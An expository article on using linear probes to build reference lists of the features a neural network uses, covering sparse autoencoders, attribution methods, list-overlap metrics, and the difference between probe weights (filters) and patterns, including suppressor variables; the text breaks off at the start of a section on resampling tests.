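# Linear Probes as a Reference for Which Features a Neural Network Uses

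## What a linear probe is and how it yields a list of features

A linear probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on the internal activity of a neural network, without changing the network, to find out what information that activity carries. Probes are among the most common tools in interpretability research, which studies what neural networks compute internally and how those computations produce their behaviour. Researchers also use probes to make a reference list of the features a network uses. A probe assigns a weight to each unit it reads, so researchers can rank the units by weight and treat the top of the ranking as the correct list. They then score other methods for finding important features by how closely the results match this list. How useful these scores are depends on how the list was made and what its makers meant by "feature".

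### Activations and probes

A neural network processes an input in a sequence of layers. For each input, each layer computes a vector of numbers, called an activation, that later layers use. A language model computes an activation at each layer for every token (a word or a piece of a word), so a researcher who wants a single vector per text has to pick one token's activation or combine several. *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* (2026) compares four options: the last token, the mean, the maximum, and a weighted sum.

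To build a probe for sentiment, say, a researcher takes film reviews that people have already labelled positive or negative, runs the network on each, stores the activation h at a chosen layer, and fits a classifier that maps h to the label. The usual classifier is logistic regression:

p(y = 1 | h) = σ(w · h + b), with σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here y is the label, w holds one weight for each entry of h, b is a constant, and σ squeezes any number into the range between 0 and 1. Fitting means finding the w and b that minimise a loss over N labelled examples:

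L = −(1/N) Σᵢ [ yᵢ log pᵢ + (1 − yᵢ) log(1 − pᵢ) ] + λ₁ Σⱼ |wⱼ| + λ₂ Σⱼ wⱼ²

The bracketed part grows when the probe assigns a high probability to the wrong label. The other two terms penalise large weights, and most probes include only one of them. The choice affects which units end up on the list. The L2 penalty (the squares) pulls each weight toward zero in proportion to its size, so weights become small but almost never vanish, and units that carry the same information share the weight among them. The L1 penalty (the absolute values) pulls equally hard at every size, so a unit gets a weight of exactly zero if using it would improve the predictions by less than it would add to the penalty. Researchers then judge the probe on held-out examples, which were not used in the fitting. They report accuracy, F1, which combines the share of flagged cases that are right (precision) with the share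 of true cases that the probe flags (recall), and AUC, the chance that a random positive example scores above a random negative one.

The method in this form goes back to *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016), which compares probes to thermometers that measure a network at many points without affecting it. According to *Probing Artificial Neural Networks* (Ivanova, Hewitt and Zaslavsky, 2021), neuroscience researchers were already training classifiers on brain recordings in the early 2000s, and several groups applied the idea to artificial networks around the same time as Alain and Bengio.

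Two results from that 2016 paper still affect how one should read a probe score. On ResNet-50, an image classifier, the probes' validation error fell almost continuously, from 99 percent at the input to 31 percent at the deepest block. A layer cannot contain information about the image that the layer before it lacked, but deeper layers arrange the information so that a weighted sum can extract it, and a linear probe measures this accessibility. Alain and Bengio also probed a small network for handwritten digits before any training. Its randomly initialised layers reduced the test error from 8 percent to 2 percent, which shows that a probe can do well on a network that has learned nothing.

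### What counts as a feature, and what counts as using it

Researchers use "feature" in three senses, and lists based on different senses are not comparable. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues, 2023) uses the word for a property of the input that most people would recognise, such as whether a text is in French. Other authors use it for a hidden unit (one coordinate of the activation, often called a neuron). Many recent papers use it for a latent of a sparse autoencoder (SAE).

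SAEs are used because neurons are hard to interpret individually. A single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, and a layer can represent more properties than it has neurons. An SAE is a second, smaller model that learns, without labels, to reconstruct each activation h from a few active parts. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark suite for SAEs, gives the standard form. An encoder computes z = ReLU(W_E h + b_E), where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. A decoder then computes the reconstruction ĥ = W_D z + b_D. Training minimises ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ‖z‖₁, where the first term penalises reconstruction error and the second penalises activity in z. Each entry zᵢ is a latent, and the matching column of W_D is its decoder direction dᵢ, the vector that the latent adds to the reconstruction when active. There are usually many more latents than neurons, but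 only a few are active at a time.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, defines a feature more strictly, as something that both predicts a concept and is causally relevant to it. By that standard, the entries on a probe's list are only candidate features.

The survey's demand rests on a distinction between encoded and used properties. A property is encoded in a layer if a probe can recover it from the activations. It is used if changing it inside the network changes the output. A property can be encoded without being used. Ivanova and colleagues borrow an example from neuroscience, in which a good enough decoder could identify objects from the activity of the retina, even though the retina does not recognise objects. Similarly, a neural network's activations may hold information left over from earlier processing that no later layer uses.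 A network may also use a property in a form that a linear probe's weighted sum cannot extract, since most operations between layers are nonlinear.

### Attribution methods and the missing answer key

Probes help to grade attribution methods, which score each feature's contribution to a model's output f(x) for one input x. The survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) shows how much these scores depend on prior choices, above all the baseline x′, an input that represents the absence of features. The baseline may be all zeros, an average, or a sample from the training data.

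Gradient times input multiplies the slope of the output with respect to a feature by the feature's value, or by its distance from the baseline. It takes little compute, but it captures only the slope at one point, so a feature whose effect has levelled off scores near zero even if it contributed a lot to the output.

Integrated gradients averages the slope along the straight line from the baseline to the input:

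IGⱼ = (xⱼ − x′ⱼ) ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xⱼ( x′ + α(x − x′) ) dα

The scores add up to f(x) − f(x′), so the method accounts for the whole difference between the input and the baseline.

SHAP uses the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its members. The Shapley value of feature j is the average change in the model's output when j is switched on, taken over every possible order of switching the features on one at a time. These scores also add up to the full difference between the output with all features on and the output with all features off. The difficulty is defining the output while some features are still off. One convention fills the gaps with baseline values, and another averages over realistic inputs that share the features already switched on. Sarpong and Commey point out that the two agree only if the features are statistically independent.

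In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) ablate an SAE latent by setting its activation to zero partway through the model's computation, running the rest, and recording the change in an output score. Because ablation changes the computation and measures the effect, it comes closest to directly testing whether the network uses a feature.

Most differences between attribution methods vanish on a linear model. Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026) note in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* that for a linear probe, gradient times input, integrated gradients and SHAP all reduce to (xⱼ − x′ⱼ)wⱼ, the weight times the input's difference from its baseline. The score still differs from the weight. A latent with weight 3 that sits 0.1 above its baseline scores 0.3, while a latent with weight 0.5 that sits 2 above its baseline scores 1, so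 the second ranks higher by attribution despite its smaller weight.

Attribution methods disagree on deep networks. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison by Krishna and colleagues of six methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (2026), which deals with heatmaps for image classifiers, calls the ground truth for real data "fundamentally ill-defined", since nobody knows in advance which features a trained network relies on. This makes it hard to tell which explanation is right. A person can outline the bird in a photograph, but the network may have recognised the bird by the branches behind it. Treating the outline as ground truth confuses two things that *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (2026) separates: the features that make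 the label true and the features that affect the model's prediction. Attribution methods are meant to identify the latter.

Without knowing which features a network uses, even a failed test is hard to interpret. Xie and Al-Moubayed observe that on ordinary film reviews, a near-zero correlation between attribution scores and measured effects could mean either that the attribution method is bad or that the measurement is too insensitive to detect any effect. A probe fitted to the network's own activations seems to solve this problem, because it produces a definite list of features that comes from the model rather than from a person's outline.

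### Four routes from a probe to a list

The simplest way to get a list of features from a probe is to fit it with an L1 penalty and keep every unit whose weight is not zero. Xie and Al-Moubayed did this on the language model GPT-2 Small, using an SAE with 32,768 latents and a set of film reviews. About 1,400 latents, or roughly 4 percent, kept a non-zero weight. For several analyses, they also required a latent to be active on at least 5 percent of examples, which left 116. The length of the list depends on the penalty strength and filters the researcher chooses, so it is not a finding about the network. The list also depends on the scale of the latents, because a latent with larger values can contribute the same amount to the probe's output with a smaller weight, and so incurs a smaller penalty. *The Hypocrisy Gap* (2026) therefore rescales every latent to the same spread before fitting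 an L1 probe for whether a claim is true.

Another way to get a list is to fix its length, k, in advance and look for the best k units. Gurnee and colleagues call the result a k-sparse probe, a linear classifier with at most k non-zero weights. Searching every combination is hard because 16,384 latents form about 134 million pairs, and the number grows rapidly with k. In practice, researchers score units one by one and keep the k highest. One common score is the absolute difference between a unit's mean activation on positive and negative examples. Others are the size of its weight in an L1 probe and its mutual information with the label. Gurnee and colleagues added an iterative method, which refits the probe on fewer and fewer units, and an exact method, which proves its choice optimal when k is small. They then refitted a logistic regression on the chosen units and tested it on held-out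 data.

Whether the probe itself selects the features depends on how the latents are scored. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025), which used 113 labelled datasets, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues selected latents by mean difference, with k = 16 for readability and k = 128 for performance, and only then trained an L1 probe on them. Karvonen and colleagues also select by mean difference, mostly with k = 1. In both cases, the probe only tests how well the selected latents predict. Chanin and colleagues instead select with a probe, training one with an L1 penalty on all latents and taking the k largest weights. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) fits a separate one-latent probe for every latent on each of 61 tasks and records the best one for each task. Papers call all of these methods sparse probing, so a reader has to check which step selected the features.

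A researcher with a probe on raw activations can translate its weights into coefficients on SAE latents. The SAE writes the activation as h ≈ Σᵢ zᵢdᵢ plus a constant, so the probe's score is w · h ≈ Σᵢ zᵢ(w · dᵢ) plus a constant. The coefficient cᵢ = w · dᵢ is how much the probe's score changes for each unit of latent i. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) used the absolute size of cᵢ to rank the 16,384 latents of an SAE for Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, for a probe that separates true from false statements.

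This ranking ignores how often and how strongly a latent is active, so it can mislead. Chanin and colleagues studied a probe for "this word starts with S" in a smaller Gemma model. One latent lay close to the probe's direction and looked like the obvious "starts with S" latent. Another, which responds to the word "short", had only about a fifth of that alignment but fired about five times as strongly, so it contributed a similar amount of the "starts with S" direction. Ranking by cᵢ alone puts it far down the list. Tiwari and colleagues therefore built a second list by learning, for each latent, a weight between 0 and 1 that accounts for both alignment and activation. Thirty latents had weights above 0.5.

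In the last route, the researcher trains one probe for each of many properties and lists the properties that the activations encode, rather than ranking units for one property. Gurnee and colleagues covered more than 100 properties in seven language models, including the language of a document and the occupation of a person. Because the list contains properties of the input, using it to grade a method that scores neurons requires first matching each property to neurons or other units, and some properties may have no match. *Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model* (2026) reports a linear probe that predicts the error in a particle's reconstructed direction with an AUC of 0.925, although no single SAE latent passes the paper's tests for that quantity. The probe can combine all 256 dimensions of the activation, whereas a single latent has only its own value.

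### Measuring how far two lists agree

Several metrics measure how well a method's features agree with a probe-derived list. Precision at k is the share of the method's top k features that appear in the reference list. Jaccard overlap, |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|, divides the number of features that two lists share by the number that appear in either. Spearman correlation compares whole rankings. For n features without ties, it is ρ = 1 − 6Σdᵢ² / (n(n² − 1)), where dᵢ is the difference between the two ranks of feature i. It is 1 for identical rankings, about 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for reversed ones. Xie and Al-Moubayed calculate the correlation only over features with non-zero probe scores, because thousands of features that share a weight of zero would otherwise count as agreement.

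These numbers mean little without a chance level for comparison. If one list of k features is fixed and another k are drawn at random from the same pool of n, each draw has a probability of k/n of landing on the first list, so the expected overlap is k²/n. For example, if two top-50 lists from a pool of 1,000 latents share 20, precision at 50 is 0.4. The lists contain 50 + 50 − 20 = 80 different features, so the Jaccard overlap is 20/80 = 0.25. The overlap expected by chance is 50²/1,000 = 2.5 features, with a standard deviation of about 1.5, so an overlap of 20 is eight times the chance level and far outside random variation. *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* (2026) tests its overlaps with the hypergeometric distribution, which gives the exact probability of each overlap under random selection.

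The same overlap between two rankings can look weak or strong depending on how it is measured. Tiwari and colleagues compared their probe ranking of the latents with a ranking by how sensitive the model's own True/False answer is to each latent. The Jaccard values and multiples of chance below are calculated from their counts.

| Top k of 16,384 | Shared latents | Share of the list | Jaccard | Expected by chance | Multiple of chance |
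|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 2 | 12.5% | 0.07 | 0.02 | about 128 |
| 50 | 7 | 14% | 0.08 | 0.15 | about 46 |
| 100 | 12 | 12% | 0.06 | 0.61 | about 20 |
| 200 | 22 | 11% | 0.06 | 2.44 | about 9 |

The shared fraction hardly changes, while the multiple of chance drops from 128 to 9. The lists are related, since they overlap more than chance would predict (last column), but most of their entries differ (third column). The third column matters more for a reference list, because a method that misses seven out of eight entries does not reproduce the list, however far above chance the overlap is.

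The overlap expected by chance also depends on which latents the pool includes. If the two top-50 lists in the worked example came from the 116 latents that survived Xie and Al-Moubayed's filters, the expected overlap would be 50²/116, or about 21.6, so sharing 20 would be slightly worse than chance. Including latents that never fire on the data enlarges the pool and lowers the expected overlap, which can make even a small overlap look impressive.

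The same measures can test a single list. Its stability is how much of it stays the same when the data, random seed or settings change. Its distinctiveness is how much it differs from the lists for other concepts and for controls. High overlap alone does not make a list correct. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) ranked latents by three statistics and found substantial Jaccard overlap between the top-100 sets. Yet the vast majority of the selected latents responded to particular tokens or short phrases, and none responded to reasoning.

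### The case for using a probe as the reference

The most explicit use of probes as a reference is in a benchmark by Karvonen and colleagues, which trains one logistic probe on the model's activations for each letter of the alphabet and uses the probes as "ground truths for the feature directions in the model". It then looks for words on which a sparse autoencoder's (SAE's) latents for a letter, such as its "starts with S" latents, account for less of the probe's direction than the activation contains. If other latents make up the shortfall, the benchmark counts it against the SAE. It skips every word that the probe gets wrong. Chanin and colleagues introduced the comparison and found that no SAE they tested matched the probes at recognising first letters.

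First letters are the best case for this approach because their labels are beyond dispute. Anyone can check that "short" starts with S, but no one can directly check what a latent stands for. Testing the probe on held-out examples shows whether it has learned something general. Alain and Bengio point out that the loss is convex, so the optimiser cannot get stuck in a poor local solution. Probes are also fast. On a consumer graphics card, Karvonen and colleagues' sparse-probing test takes 15 minutes to set up and about 3 minutes for each SAE.

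There is also evidence that linear probes detect features well when the true features are known. *SynthSAEBench* (2026) plants features in artificial activations and trains a probe for each of the 4,096 most frequent ones. The probes reach a mean F1 of 0.974, compared with roughly 0.88 for the best SAE. However, the setting was built to suit linear probes, and they had the advantage of seeing the labels. The test also measures only how well they detect a feature, not whether their weights identify the right units.

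The argument for linear probes that leads most directly to a list of features is that their weights are readable. Barez and colleagues trace the practice of reading the weights this way to Dalvi and colleagues, who in 2019 used the weights of a probing classifier to identify neurons that had learned a concept. The approach is more appealing with SAE latents, which often come with short descriptions of what activates them. Practitioners sometimes claim without qualification that the weights of a sparse probe fitted to the latents show which features matter and by how much.

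The last argument for using a probe as the reference is that it is independent of the attribution methods being tested. A probe needs no gradients of the model's output and no Shapley values, so an attribution method cannot score well merely because the reference came from the same procedure. This holds if the attribution method explains the network, as in Tiwari and colleagues, where one ranking comes from the probe and the other from the model's answer. It fails if researchers apply the attribution method to the probe itself. In Xie and Al-Moubayed's linear setting, the attribution methods explain the probe's own output, and every attribution score contains the probe's weight as a factor, so comparing the scores with the weights would partly compare the weights with themselves. Xie and Al-Moubayed avoid this by testing all of the rankings, including the weights, against interventions on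 the language model.

*Calibrated concept profiles* (2026) objects even to the careful version, on the grounds that a probe does not show which neurons carry a property, gives no chance level for comparing two concepts, and is not causal. Barez and colleagues consider it proper to use probes to establish that a property is present, compare layers or generate hypotheses, but improper to use them to claim that the model uses the property. They also ask researchers to report whether findings hold across seeds and data splits.

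Much of the disagreement arises because the arguments support different claims. Correct labels and held-out accuracy are good evidence that a layer encodes a property, but the result depends on which positive and negative examples the dataset contrasts. Gurnee and colleagues give the example of a probe for politicians whose negative examples are random words, which cannot distinguish "politician" from "person" and will mix the two in its list. Accuracy is much weaker evidence about the individual entries. If two latents are active on the same texts, a probe can predict equally well with either, and an L1 penalty may keep one and drop the other, so the list looks more definite than the evidence for it. A probe can also give weight to a suppressor, a feature unrelated to the label that improves prediction by cancelling noise in another feature. Held-out accuracy also does not depend on whether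 the network uses any of the listed units. When Tiwari and colleagues ablated latents that ranked high for the probe but not for the model, the model's answers changed far less often than when they ablated latents that ranked high for both.

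## What theory says a probe's weights can show

A probe's weights combine the units of a layer so that the result predicts the label as well as possible. Anyone who reads them as a list of the units that carry a concept assumes that a unit gets a large weight exactly when the concept strongly affects it. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, showed that this assumption fails for classifiers trained on brain recordings. Their argument uses only the algebra of linear models, so it also holds for probes on neural networks.

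### Filters and patterns

Haufe and colleagues separate two vectors. The filter is the weight vector w, which turns an activation h into the probe's reading ŝ = w · h. The pattern a gives the average change in each unit when the reading rises by one. To find it, subtract the mean from every unit and write the activation as

h = a ŝ + ε

where ε is the part of the activation that is uncorrelated with the reading. Taking the covariance of both sides with ŝ removes ε and leaves Cov(h, ŝ) = a Var(ŝ). Because ŝ is itself w · h, the left side equals Σw, where Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations. Therefore

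a = Σw / Var(ŝ)

Up to scale, then, the pattern is the covariance of the activations times the weights. Entry j of Σw is the sum of all the units' weights, each multiplied by that unit's covariance with unit j. A unit with zero weight can therefore have a large pattern value if it covaries with units that have large weights, and a unit with a large weight can have a pattern value of zero if the terms cancel. If no two units are correlated, only one term remains, and aⱼ is proportional to wⱼ times the variance of unit j. The filter and the pattern then pick out the same units, but may rank them differently if the units' variances differ.

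The distinction divides the usual ways of making a list. For a least-squares probe, w = Σ⁻¹Cov(h, y), so Σw is just Cov(h, y), the covariance of each unit with the label, taken one unit at a time. With a two-valued label, that is proportional to the difference between the unit's mean on positive examples and its mean on negative ones. Researchers who select latents by mean difference, as Kantamneni and colleagues and Karvonen and colleagues do, are ranking them by pattern. Those who keep the non-zero or largest weights of an L1 probe, as Xie and Al-Moubayed do, are ranking them by filter. (The equality is only approximate for logistic regression and for probes with a penalty.)

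### A large weight on a unit with no information

Haufe and colleagues' simplest example has two units. One holds the concept plus noise, x₁ = s + n, and the other holds the same noise alone, x₂ = n. Let s be +1 or −1 with equal probability, and let n be independent normal noise with a standard deviation of 2. A probe given only x₁ is right 69 percent of the time, and a probe given only x₂ is right half the time. A probe given both can compute x₁ − x₂ = s and is always right. Its weights are (1, −1), so ranking the units by weight size ties x₂ with x₁.

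The pattern gives a different answer. The variance of x₁ is 1 + 4 = 5, the variance of x₂ is 4, and their covariance is 4, so

Σw = (5 × 1 − 4 × 1, 4 × 1 − 4 × 1) = (1, 0)

Here x₂ is a suppressor, and its pattern value is exactly zero.

A suppressor can even get the larger weight. In another of Haufe and colleagues' examples, two classes differ only in the first unit, yet the best possible classifier gives the second unit twice the weight, with the same sign. The sign of a weight therefore doesn't show whether a unit rises or falls with the concept. An L1 penalty doesn't solve the problem either. In the worked example, dropping x₂ would cut accuracy from 100 to 69 percent, so a probe with a moderate penalty keeps it.

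Haufe and colleagues also measured the error in a 64-channel simulation, in which a strong distractor overlapped the signal in one corner of a grid and appeared alone in another. Over 100 simulated datasets, the weights of an unpenalised classifier had a correlation of only 0.44 with the true pattern. An L1 penalty raised that to 0.65 and an L2 penalty to 0.76, while the patterns computed from the same classifiers reached 0.96 to 0.99. All the classifiers consistently put large weights on the corner that held only the distractor, so a feature that a probe ranks highly in every repetition can still be a suppressor.

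### Whether the network uses the suppressor

Wilming, Budding and colleagues (2023) take roughly the position that x₂ should never be on the list. In *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables*, they argue that a method should call a feature important only if it is statistically related to the label, and that influencing the model's output is not enough. Their example is a disease marker whose normal level differs between the sexes. A model diagnoses better if it subtracts the baseline for the patient's sex, even when the disease is equally common in men and women. A doctor who reads that sex was important to the diagnosis may wrongly conclude that sex affects the risk of disease.

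That rule is good for someone who wants to learn about the disease, but it gives the wrong answer to someone who wants to know how the model works, since the model does use the patient's sex. The same holds inside a network. Suppose that the layer after x₁ and x₂ computes x₁ − x₂ and bases its answer on the result. Setting x₂ to zero lowers the accuracy from 100 to 69 percent, so the network uses x₂. Which features belong on the list depends on whether "used" means informative about the concept or causally involved in the output.

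The probe cannot settle which of the two lists applies to a given network. Consider three networks that share the activations x₁ = s + n and x₂ = n but differ in what their later layers do:

| What the later layers read | Probe weights | Pattern | Units that change the output |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ − x₂ | (1, −1) | (1, 0) | x₁ and x₂ |
| x₁ only | (1, −1) | (1, 0) | x₁ |
| neither unit | (1, −1) | (1, 0) | none |

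The probe is trained only on activations and labels, which are identical in all three cases, so its weights are identical too. No formula that uses only the probe and its data can recover the last column. Recovering it requires information from the later layers, such as a gradient of the network's output or the result of an ablation.

The pattern does help show whether the network depends on the concept at all. Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, give the argument for a network whose later part is linear, with output r · h. If the concept changes by δ, the activation moves by δa and the output by δ(r · a), so the output does not depend on the concept exactly when r · a = 0. Using the filter instead of the pattern can give a false positive or a false negative. If r = (0, 1), the output is pure noise and r · a = 0, but r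 · w = −1, which wrongly suggests dependence. If r = (1, 1), the output is s + 2n, which does depend on the concept, but r · w = 0. The pattern is therefore the right direction to test, but the test also needs r, which comes from the network, not the probe.

### Duplicate features make the list arbitrary

Suppose now that x₁ and x₂ always have the same value x. The probe's score is (w₁ + w₂)x + b, so the prediction loss depends only on the sum of the weights, and the penalty alone decides how to split it. If the best sum is 2, the options include:

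| Weights | L1 penalty (sum of sizes) | L2 penalty (sum of squares) |
|---|---|---|
| (2, 0) | 2 | 4 |
| (1.5, 0.5) | 2 | 2.5 |
| (1, 1) | 2 | 2 |
| (0, 2) | 2 | 4 |

The L1 penalty is the same in every row, so which unit gets on the list may depend on the order in which the fitting algorithm visits them. The L2 penalty is lowest when the two units share the weight equally. The elastic net, which adds both penalties, also makes them share it equally because only the L2 part differs between rows.

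Exact duplicates are rare, and with near duplicates the L1 solution is unique, but small accidents of the data determine it. Take a least-squares probe on two units rescaled to the same spread, with a loss of half the mean squared error plus λ times the sum of the absolute weights. Let ρ be the correlation between the units, and let c₁ and c₂ be their correlations with the label, with c₁ the larger. Solving for the minimum shows that the second unit gets a weight of exactly zero whenever

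c₂ − λ ≤ ρ(c₁ − λ)

With ρ = 0.999, c₁ = 0.6 and λ = 0.1, the second unit drops out if its correlation with the label is just 0.0005 lower than the first unit's. With 1,000 training examples, the sampling error in the difference between the two correlations is about 0.001, twice that. So even if the two units are equally good predictors, the probe will drop one of them on most training sets, and it is equally likely to drop either. The probe's accuracy hardly changes, whichever it drops.

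This puts a ceiling on how well two lists can agree. If each of 50 entries has one such twin and every choice is random, two runs will share 25 entries on average. The Jaccard overlap is then 25/75, or one third, although the two probes make practically the same predictions. (Resampling studies, the subject of the next section, measure how unstable the lists are in practice.)

Ranking units by pattern avoids an arbitrary choice between duplicates, since duplicates have the same covariance with the label and so get the same score. However, the resulting list is longer and less specific. Haufe and colleagues point out that if two processes occur together in the data, the pattern for one also highlights the units of the other, and no analysis of the same data can separate them. For example, if every French text in a dataset is also a legal document, the pattern for "French" will include the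 units for legal language.

### Raw weights depend on the scale of the units

A unit with larger values needs a smaller weight to have the same effect on a probe's output, and for SAE latents the scale is partly a convention. A latent enters the reconstruction only through the product zᵢdᵢ, so doubling zᵢ and halving dᵢ leaves the reconstruction unchanged but halves the weight that an unpenalised probe needs. Sorting raw weights can therefore compare numbers measured on different scales.

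Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022), in *Navigating Neural Space*, show how much feature scale can distort a probe's weights. In a two-dimensional example, they multiplied the axis that carries the concept by 1,000. The logistic-regression weight on that axis shrank in proportion, and the weight vector turned away from the concept's true direction. Rescaling the units before fitting brings the probe closer to the true direction, including in their image classifiers, but the patterns were even closer.

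The pattern also depends on each unit's scale. Doubling a unit's activations doubles its covariance with the label, so its pattern value rises, while its weight would fall. Using correlation instead of covariance removes the effect of scale but makes the values depend on noise again, because a noisy unit correlates less with the label even if the concept affects it just as strongly. In Haufe and colleagues' simulation, the correlations matched the true pattern at 0.87, clearly worse than the covariances.

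### Why attribution methods agree on a linear probe

A weight multiplied by a change in its unit does not depend on the unit's scale, because rescaling the unit changes the weight by the inverse factor. The main attribution methods also reduce to this product on a linear probe, because the probe's slopes are constant. Let f(x) = w · x + b be the probe's score before the sigmoid, x the input to explain, and x′ the baseline.

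- **Gradient times (input − baseline).** The slope of f with respect to feature j is wⱼ, so the score is wⱼ(xⱼ − x′ⱼ).
- **Integrated gradients.** The slope is wⱼ at every point between the baseline and the input. Its average is wⱼ, and the score is again wⱼ(xⱼ − x′ⱼ).
- **SHAP with independent features.** Switching on feature j replaces its average value with xⱼ. The output changes by wⱼ times the difference, whichever other features are already on, so averaging over all orders changes nothing. With the average as the baseline, the score is wⱼ(xⱼ − x′ⱼ).

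Replacing a feature with its baseline value and recording the drop in f gives the same number. Fel and colleagues prove the corresponding result for directions in activation space. Using these methods to explain a linear probe therefore cannot show which of them is better, because they all get the same score, as Xie and Al-Moubayed found in practice.

Explaining a probe's probability instead of its score does not change how gradient times input or integrated gradients ranks the features of a given input. The sigmoid multiplies every feature's slope by the same factor at any given point, so each method's attributions for that input change only by one common factor.

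SHAP gives different results if it accounts for the dependence between features. If two duplicate features have weights 2 and 0, knowing the value of either one reveals the other, so either one alone shifts the expected output by the full amount. The Shapley value therefore splits the credit equally, and the feature with zero weight gets half. A test that uses the L1 weights as the reference would count this as an error, although the two features carry the same information and the probe's choice between them was arbitrary.

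### Which attribution methods give credit to suppressors

Because the attribution scores contain the weight, they have the same problem with suppressors. *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues, 2023) analyzes this problem for a wide range of methods. In its example, x₁ is the label (+1 or −1) plus noise, and x₂, the suppressor, is only noise. The two noises have standard deviations s₁ and s₂ and correlation c. The best possible classifier has weights α and −αcs₁/s₂, where α sets the length of the weight vector. With no correlation, the suppressor gets no weight. With c = 0.5, its weight is half the size of x₁'s if the standard deviations are equal, and can be more than twice the size if the noise in x₁ is much larger than the noise in x₂.

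| Method | What it measures | Score of the suppressor x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | slope of the output | −αcs₁/s₂ |
| SHAP, independent features | average effect of switching the feature on | −αcs₁x₂/s₂ |
| Pixel flipping | rise in squared error without the feature | α²c²s₁² |
| Permutation importance | rise in squared error after shuffling the feature | 2α²c²s₁² |
| Pattern | covariance with the model's output | 0 |
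| FIRM | how much the average output varies with the feature | 0 |

Integrated gradients, LIME (which fits a simple linear model around one input) and counterfactual explanations (which search for the smallest change that flips the decision) also assign non-zero importance to the suppressor. For integrated gradients, the paper gives a formula with squared feature values that does not follow from its own definition. The correct result is the weight times the distance from the baseline, which is also non-zero. The methods that give the suppressor zero importance all use the correlations in the data, whereas most of the others use only the model.

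Wilming and colleagues count it as an error when a method credits the suppressor, because they require an important feature to be statistically related to the label. Under the causal reading, the same proofs count in favour of the methods, because the classifier does compute with x₂ and performs worse without it, as pixel flipping detects. The disagreement matters when a probe is the reference, because the choice of reference list partly determines which method scores best. A list of the probe's largest weights includes suppressors, so a method such as the pattern scores worse for leaving them out. A list of the largest mean differences excludes suppressors, so gradients and SHAP score worse for including them.

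### Patterns in non-linear models and in concept removal

The formula a = Σw / Var(ŝ) needs a single weight vector, which a non-linear model does not have. For such models, *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen, 2025) introduces PatternLocal, which fits a linear approximation to the model around each input, as LIME does. It then computes the pattern of that approximation from training examples, counting those near the input more heavily.

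Their worked example has three features, x₁ = s₁ + n, x₂ = s₂ − n and x₃ = n, and a label that depends on whether s₁ and s₂ have the same sign. The best classifier uses the product (x₁ − x₃)(x₂ + x₃). Its slopes are proportional to

(x₂ + x₃, x₁ − x₃, x₁ − x₂ − 2x₃)

The third slope is usually not zero, so gradients and LIME assign importance to x₃, which is pure noise. But the slopes always satisfy w₁ − w₂ + w₃ = 0, and the covariance of x₃ with the linear approximation is Var(n) times that sum, so the pattern value of x₃ is zero. This assumes that the covariances near the input match those in the whole dataset, which requires a wide neighbourhood. In a very narrow one, the weighted examples scatter almost equally in all directions, so Σ is nearly a multiple of the identity matrix and the pattern is nearly proportional to the filter.

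On a benchmark of synthetic images with known answers, PatternLocal beat the other attribution methods on the non-linear tasks. But on the task with shifted and rotated shapes on correlated noise, it did no better than two edge detectors that don't use the model, and sometimes did worse. It also needs enough training data near each input and features that mean the same thing across examples. Pixels in ordinary photographs often don't meet the second requirement, but units in a layer meet it more easily because each unit has the same weights for every input.

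The difference between filter and pattern also affects attempts to delete a concept from a network. In the two-unit example, subtracting the activation's component along the filter direction (1, −1) changes (s + n, n) to (s/2 + n, s/2 + n). The concept is still there, and half of it has moved into x₂, which did not contain it before. Removing the pattern direction (1, 0) instead leaves (0, n), with no trace of the concept. Fel and colleagues show that whenever a concept varies independently of everything else, subtracting along its pattern removes all the linearly readable information about it, while projecting out a different direction leaves some behind. For each latent in an SAE, the encoder weights act as a filter and the decoder direction as a pattern.

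Experiments on image classifiers agree with the theory. Pahde and colleagues added artificial concepts, such as a printed timestamp, to medical images and measured how each concept changed the activations. In all 13 convolutional layers of one network, and on all three of their controlled datasets, the pattern was closer to the true direction of change than the weights of a linear classifier were. The weights were better at separating images with the concept from images without it, so choosing between the two by accuracy would have selected the direction that described the concept less well.

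Fel and colleagues tested the two directions by their effect on a classifier's behaviour. They built a set of bird photographs in which every landbird appears on land and every waterbird on water, so that a classifier can succeed by looking only at the background. They then trained classifiers with a penalty for relying on a "background" direction v, which they chose by maximising

R²(v) × V(v)^γ

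where R² is how well the reading along v predicts the background and V is the variance of the activations along v. Setting γ = 0 gives the least-squares probe, and γ = 1 gives the difference of means, which is the pattern. With γ = 0, accuracy on the worst combination of bird and background was only about 61 percent for a linear classifier and 63 percent for a non-linear one. It rose quickly with γ and levelled off between 1 and 2. In their main tests with the difference of means, the corresponding figures were above 95 and 94 percent.

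The success of the difference of means depended on the data used to compute it. Fel and colleagues used 64 birds, each shown on both backgrounds, so that only the background differed between the two groups. The difference of means would have mixed bird and background if they had computed it on the training photographs, where the two always go together.

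## Resampling tests of whether the same features come back

When some features are near-duplicates, or twins, two equally accurate probes can list different features. To measure how much the lists differ in practice, researchers change something that should not matter, refit the probe and compare the results. The table lists six such changes. Each check misses any differences that would come from changing what it keeps fixed.

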